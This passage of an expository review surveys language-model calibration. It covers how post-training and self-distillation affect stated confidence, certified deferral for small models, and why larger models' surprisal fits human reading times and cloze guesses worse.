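Within each family, calibration error falls steadily as accuracy rises. Across all six models the correlation is exactly zero, because the more accurate family has larger errors at every size. Similar differences between families may explain why a broad collection of models shows no trend, even though ECE on web text fell from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest and calibration improved in Anthropic's four models. The zero correlation does rule out an effect of general ability strong enough to outweigh the differences between families.

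### Answer probabilities after post-training

The argument for calibration applies to training on log loss, whereas reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward. Suppose answer A is right on 60 percent of similar questions and answer B on the other 40 percent. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that samples answers with those probabilities averages a reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that always answers A averages 0.6, so training on this reward pushes the probability of A towards 1.

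The Apple team compared three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers, both trained with log loss, were fairly well calibrated. A version trained further on preferences between pairs of answers, without log loss, was much worse calibrated. Ren and colleagues also found that chat models were worse calibrated than base models, with RMS calibration error 11.5 percent higher on average. Instruction tuning also lowers the entropy of generated text, which fits this pattern.

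Some of this damage is easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues examined assistants that Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning on people's ratings. These models looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 99 percent into 86 percent. The assistants' probabilities therefore still contained useful information about which answers were likely to be right. The researchers warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that changing the temperature can't undo.

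### Confidence that models state in words

Users of a chat service often can't see token probabilities, but they can ask the model how confident it is. This reply is generated text and may not match the probabilities behind the answer. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven post-trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

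In the copy of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option was always listed first, so a model that always chose the first letter would have scored 100 percent. After Shen shuffled the options, this strategy scored 24.8 percent.

The median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 percent for every model on both tests. The table gives accuracy and ECE in percentage points for two of the three families. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, accuracy plus ECE equals its average confidence.

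| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC sum | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 25.5 | 68.7 | 94.2 | 23.7 | 67.5 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 72.6 | 22.4 | 95.0 | 41.2 | 54.1 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 89.2 | 6.8 | 96.0 | 67.1 | 26.2 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 33.7 | 49.7 | 83.4 | 22.4 | 63.1 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 66.5 | 21.0 | 87.5 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 84.1 |
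| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 75.0 | 22.9 | 97.9 | 59.0 | 38.9 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 87.9 | 4.3 | 92.2 | 69.2 | 21.1 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 91.8 | 2.3 | 94.1 | 78.5 | 12.9 | 91.4 |

On the science questions, Gemma's ECE fell by a factor of ten from the smallest model to the largest because accuracy rose from 25.5 to 89.2 percent while average confidence stayed at about 95 percent. The same large model would be badly overconfident on a harder set of questions, as the TruthfulQA columns show.

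Stated confidence also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. For the largest Gemma model on the science questions, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half, was 0.509, almost the same as guessing. Size helped somewhat in the Qwen family, where this figure rose from 0.522 for the smallest model to 0.655 for the largest.

Changing the temperature can't calibrate the weakest models. It can move a confidence towards 50 percent but never past it, and a model with an accuracy of 25 percent needs a confidence of about 25 percent. For the smallest Gemma model on the science questions, the best temperature in Shen's search range reduced ECE only from 0.687 to 0.262. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the log-odds, reduced it to 0.030. After Platt scaling the model is nearly calibrated, but its confidence is still almost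 no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

Shen then tested whether the corrected confidence could decide when a model should answer and when it should pass a question to a person. The method used 200 questions with known answers to find a confidence threshold above which the error rate would, with 95 percent certainty, stay below a limit. With a limit of 20 percent, it found one for only three of the 22 combinations of model and test:

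| Model | Test | Questions the model answered | Errors among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a limit of 10 percent, it found none. Even the 8.1 percent error rate did not qualify, because 200 questions are too few to guarantee a rate below 10 percent. The larger models did best here mainly because they were more accurate.

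### How distillation can teach overconfidence

One cause of constant high confidence is training on answers from a teacher that has more information than the student. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees the question and help such as a correct solution, while the student sees only the question and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities, including those for the teacher's stated confidence.

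Suppose the student solves a problem in 30 percent of attempts, while the teacher, which can see the solution, always solves it. The teacher's calibrated confidence is 100 percent, and the student learns to state that figure too, although its own should be 30 percent. Zhang and colleagues prove that if such help raises the teacher's success rate, confidence calibrated for the teacher is on average too high for the student.

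Qwen3 models of six sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all stated an average confidence close to 100 percent after training with SDFT, a method in which the teacher sees a correct demonstration. When the confidence in the training text was replaced with the student's measured success rate (0.375 if 3 of 8 attempts at a problem succeeded), stated confidence rose with accuracy as the models grew. The constant confidence near 100 percent therefore came from the training target and not from a limit set by model size.

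The table shows results on chemistry questions for the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. SDPO is a version of self-distillation in which the teacher receives feedback or a successful attempt.

| Training | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model before distillation | 31.0% | 89.7% | +58.7 points |
| SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | +48.1 points |
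| SDFT with measured success rates | 50.0% | 38.2% | −11.8 points |
| SDPO | 80.6% | 93.5% | +12.9 points |
| SDPO with measured success rates | 80.3% | 77.0% | −3.3 points |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, ordinary distillation raised stated confidence but raised accuracy more, so the gap between them shrank. The same happened with both methods, with another model and on another task. These figures only partly support their claim that ordinary distillation makes overconfidence worse.

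Distillation can do more harm to the ranking of answers by confidence. On a task that required choosing and using software tools, the chance that the Qwen3 model stated strictly higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one was 0.396 before distillation and 0.085 after SDFT. Ties count as failures, so a model that nearly always states the same confidence scores low. When the training text included measured success rates, the figure was 0.555, and accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary SDFT.

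### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Since accuracy affects both the Brier score and the gap between confidence and accuracy, a fair test of model size would hold accuracy fixed. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, attempted this with three post-trained models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion). They kept only the questions from a difficult science and maths test that all three models got right or all three got wrong. This left each model with 780 right answers and 656 wrong ones, an accuracy of 54.3 percent.

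On the full test, the Brier score for confidence measured before each model answered improved with size, from 0.552 for the smallest model to 0.453 for the next and 0.219 for the largest, while accuracy rose from 36.6 to 68.0 percent. On the questions where the models were equally accurate, the Brier score became worse with each increase in size.

This is weak evidence that size harms calibration. The three models come from different companies and differ in much more than size. The selected questions are also unusual because they exclude those that divide the models. Models with equal accuracy can also differ in the refinement term of the Brier score, which depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. At 54.3 percent accuracy, a model with a constant confidence of 54.3 percent scores 0.248, while one whose confidence separates them perfectly can score zero. A worse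 score may therefore reflect worse separation, with no change in calibration.

This test also measured confidence with probes that read the models' internal states, rather than with the models' own probabilities or statements. Hager and colleagues had trained the probes on easy questions that the models answered with over 90 percent accuracy, so the training data contained few wrong answers. When they disturbed the models to get more mistakes in the training data, the Brier score no longer changed consistently with model size. The original trend may therefore reflect how the researchers trained the probes more than the models' uncertainty.

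Comparisons of leading commercial models do not isolate the effect of size either, because the models also differ in training data, design and post-training. Zhang and colleagues plotted stated confidence against accuracy on chemistry questions for models from several companies, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Almost all of them, including the most capable, stated more confidence than their accuracy justified, a pattern the researchers call a "scaling law of miscalibration". The results show that greater capability has not been enough to remove overconfidence, but not what would happen if a developer changed only a model's size.

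## Comparison with the uncertainty of human readers

Besides checking a model's calibration, researchers can test whether it is uncertain where people are. Larger models often do worse on this test, at least when researchers compare the models' probabilities with the time people take to read each word.

### Guesses and reading times

In the cloze task, many people guess the next word of an unfinished sentence. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", their guesses included "hive", "swarm" and "bee". Researchers treat the share of people who give a word as its human probability and compare it with the model's probability for that word.

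The other test uses reading times. A word's surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability that a language model gave it, so log loss is average surprisal. People tend to read surprising words more slowly. Researchers measure reading times with an eye tracker or self-paced reading, in which each key press reveals the next word. They predict these times with a regression, first from simple features such as word length and then with surprisal added. The more surprisal raises the regression's log-likelihood, the better the language model's probabilities match readers' expectations.

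This second test can't detect overconfidence that scales every word's surprisal by the same factor. If a model halved the surprisal of every word, the estimated reading time per bit would double and the regression would fit just as well. A worse fit means that the pattern of surprisal across words has changed.

### Lower perplexity and a worse fit

Early studies, mostly of small models, found that models with lower perplexity fit human reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2023, *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit...*) found the opposite in larger models. They tested five GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, eight OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion, and the four GPT-2 models. The reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace (the Natural Stories corpus) and from eye tracking of ten people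 who read 67 newspaper editorials (the Dundee corpus).

In all three families and on both corpora, each larger model fitted worse than the one before. The fit worsened roughly linearly as the logarithm of perplexity fell. However, the two smallest OPT models generally had both lower perplexity and a better fit than GPT-2 models of the same size, perhaps because of their training data.

Oh and Schuler then looked for the words responsible for the trend. Regressions based on larger models predicted too little reading time for nouns and adjectives, especially names of people and places. On these words, the largest models' surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower than the smallest models'. For modal verbs such as "could", the difference was less than 1 bit, and regressions based on larger models predicted too much reading time.

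An invented example shows how the same change can cause both errors. Suppose readers spend an extra 40 milliseconds on a name and 16 on a modal verb. A small model assigns these words surprisals of 10 and 4 bits, so a rate of 4 milliseconds per bit predicts both times exactly. A larger model lowers the surprisals to 5 and 3.5 bits. The best single rate is now 6.9 milliseconds per bit, which predicts 34 milliseconds for the name and 24 for the modal verb. The larger model's improvement on names thus also worsens the reading-time predictions for words whose surprisal has hardly changed.

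The early and late findings are compatible. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) compared models of many sizes and training stages on the same two corpora. As the models became better at predicting words, their fit to reading times first improved and then declined.

Larger models might also have memorized the test passages, which would make their surprisal too low. To test this, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, trained three models with 28 to 162 million parameters on text that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any test passage. The larger models still fitted worse on all five English corpora, so memorization does not explain the trend. Deliberately training the models on the test passages made the effect of size stronger, so memorization can exaggerate it.

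### Flattening the probabilities

If larger models are too certain for human readers, making their predictions less confident should improve the fit. Liu and colleagues tried this with the four GPT-2 models by raising the temperature above 1:

| Corpus | Best temperature, smallest to largest model | Improvement in surprisal's contribution to the fit | Smallest model's ECE before and after (percentage points) |
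|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | 2.5 for all four | 60 to 89% | 1.9 and 35.9 |
| Dundee | 2.75 to 3.25 | 23 to 43% | 1.6 and 28.7 |
| Brown | 2.5 to 2.75 | 14 to 24% | 1.7 and 33.2 |

Flattening helped every model on every corpus, and on each corpus it helped the largest model most. Larger models needed more flattening on Dundee and Brown but not on Natural Stories. The smallest model still fitted best after flattening, but by a smaller margin.

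Flattening improves the fit because it changes the surprisal of some words more than others. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two words each have a probability of 0.8, which is a surprisal of 0.32 bits. In one context a single alternative has the remaining 0.2, and in the other, four alternatives share it equally. A temperature of 2.5 lowers the first word's probability to 0.64 and the second's to 0.43, which raises their surprisals to 0.65 and 1.21 bits.

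The improvement may have little to do with human uncertainty, though, because it came mainly from words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. Flattening usually raises the surprisal of each token, and these increases add up across the word. Such words are often rare or long, and Liu and colleagues consider three explanations. Readers may have too little experience of rare words to predict them as well as a model does. The gain may be an artefact of tokenization that would vanish if every word were one token. Or readers may look several times at the words that tokenizers happen to split. Retraining GPT-2 with a vocabulary that contains every word in the reading corpora would test the second explanation.

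### The spread of people's guesses

People's guesses allow a more direct comparison. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, used 2,687 contexts from the Provo corpus of short English passages, with about 40 guesses for each. They sampled words from several models and measured the total variation distance between the model's distribution q and the human distribution p:

distance = ½ × Σ |p(word) − q(word)|

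Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move from some words to others to make the model's distribution match the human one. If people choose "hive", "swarm" and "bee" 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, and a model gives them 20, 50 and 30 percent, the distance is 0.3. Two groups of people also differ by chance, so the researchers split the human guesses in half and compare the halves to see how close a match is realistic.

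| Compared with human guesses | Average distance | ECE against the original text (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's guesses | 0.42 | 11 to 14 |
| GPT-2, smallest | 0.64 | 2 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 0.61 | 7 |
| ChatGPT, asked 40 times | 0.76 | 45 |
| ChatGPT, asked for a list of 40 words | 0.82 | 10 |

BLOOM has over a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, but its predictions match people's only slightly better. The models also differ in many ways other than size, and the researchers drew 1,000 samples per context from GPT-2 but only 40 from BLOOM, so noise may hide some of BLOOM's advantage. GPT-2 matched people worst in contexts where many words could plausibly come next. The researchers had to replace about 60 percent of GPT-2's distributions with human ones before its distances from people looked like the distances between people.

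GPT-2 looks better calibrated than people when measured by ECE, even though its guesses differ from people's much more than people's differ from each other's. Ilia and Aziz conclude that ECE is unreliable for language models. A safer, narrower conclusion is that ECE can't show whether the model's alternatives are the ones people would choose, because it evaluates only the top guess.

Human guesses are also an imperfect standard. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, found that surprisal from the smallest GPT-2 predicted reading times better than surprisal from human guesses on four of six measures, with no significant difference on the other two. One reason is that 40 to 90 guesses are too few to distinguish a word with a one-in-a-thousand chance from one with a one-in-a-million chance. Readers may register such differences even if nobody would guess either word.

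### Reversals in recent work

Larger models can be more human-like in how they predict the next word. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters with at least 100 human guesses for each of 3,085 sentences. Larger models generally ranked these guesses more like people did. But larger models in the same family fit reading times less well, as is usual, so the two tests favour different model sizes.

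The effect on reading times also varies between texts. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese models on the same 30 billion tokens and tested them on three eye-tracking corpora. The table shows how much surprisal raised the log-likelihood of total reading times late in training. The figures depend on the amount of data, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

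| Corpus | 14 million | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN (a detective novel) | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| HKP (news reports) | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| MECO (encyclopedia-style text) | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models fitted better on the novel, but on the encyclopedia-style text the largest model lost most of its predictive power. Genre alone is unlikely to explain this, because Oh and colleagues found that larger models fitted worse on English corpora, one of which is also a detective novel.

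Results from brain recordings are also mixed. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports that larger models are also worse at predicting brain scans. But stronger models are better at predicting the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks within half a second of seeing a word, according to work cited in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026).

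A large model's intermediate layers may also give more human-like predictions than its final output. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Kuribayashi and colleagues, who computed surprisal from every layer of 30 models and found that intermediate layers fitted reading times better than the final one. They chose the best layer for each dataset after seeing the results, which favours intermediate layers because there are many of them.

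### Overconfidence or greater knowledge

Larger models may fit readers worse because they are overconfident. Or they may know more than readers do and be right to be more certain. The two readings make different predictions:

| Question | If larger models are overconfident | If they know more | Result for base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do their probabilities match new text? | Less well as size increases | Yes, at every size | Yes, closely |
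| What does flattening do to calibration? | Improves it | Harms it | Makes ECE over ten times worse |
| Do they predict text better than people? | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Where is the mismatch with readers largest? | Wherever confidence is too high | On names and rare words | On names, other nouns and adjectives |

Greater knowledge explains these results better. Liu and colleagues found that the largest GPT-2 was slightly better calibrated than the smallest, although its surprisal fits readers worse. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports that people had lower accuracy and higher perplexity than GPT-2 large and a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. A model with low average calibration error could still be overconfident about names.

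Oh and Linzen use the example of a sentence about the city where Elvis Presley was born. A model that has learned the fact correctly gives "Tupelo" a high probability, but the word will surprise a reader who doesn't know it. A child hears or reads at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. Models also have near-perfect access to earlier words in a text, which readers partly forget. As evidence, Oh and Linzen cite experiments in which limiting a model's access to earlier words improved its fit to reading times. In another experiment, some training on biology and physics texts helped models predict how experts in those subjects read, but too much made the predictions worse.

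Michaelov and Levy propose that readers' knowledge matters less than the time available. The eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, probably too soon for the reader to use everything the context implies. Reading times would then mostly reflect which words commonly follow the previous one or two, and a model that uses more of the context would fit worse even if the reader knew the same facts. In three model families, the versions whose surprisal most resembled these simple word statistics also correlated best with reading times. This could explain why larger models match unhurried guesses better but reading times worse. The Chinese results limit the explanation, because the largest model differed from three-word statistics equally on the novel and the news reports, but its fit fell from its peak by at most 3 percent on the novel and by 24 to 41 percent on the news.

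The guessing data also suggest that language models are not simply overconfident. Jacobs and Grobol's best model gave an average probability of only about 0.25 to words that about 75 percent of people chose. The task may partly explain this gap, because people completing a sentence tend to pick an obvious noun, while ordinary text could continue with an adjective first. Overconfidence is more plausible for ChatGPT, which had been through post-training. When Ilia and Aziz asked it for one word at a time, it gave its most frequent answers far more often than those answers matched the original text.
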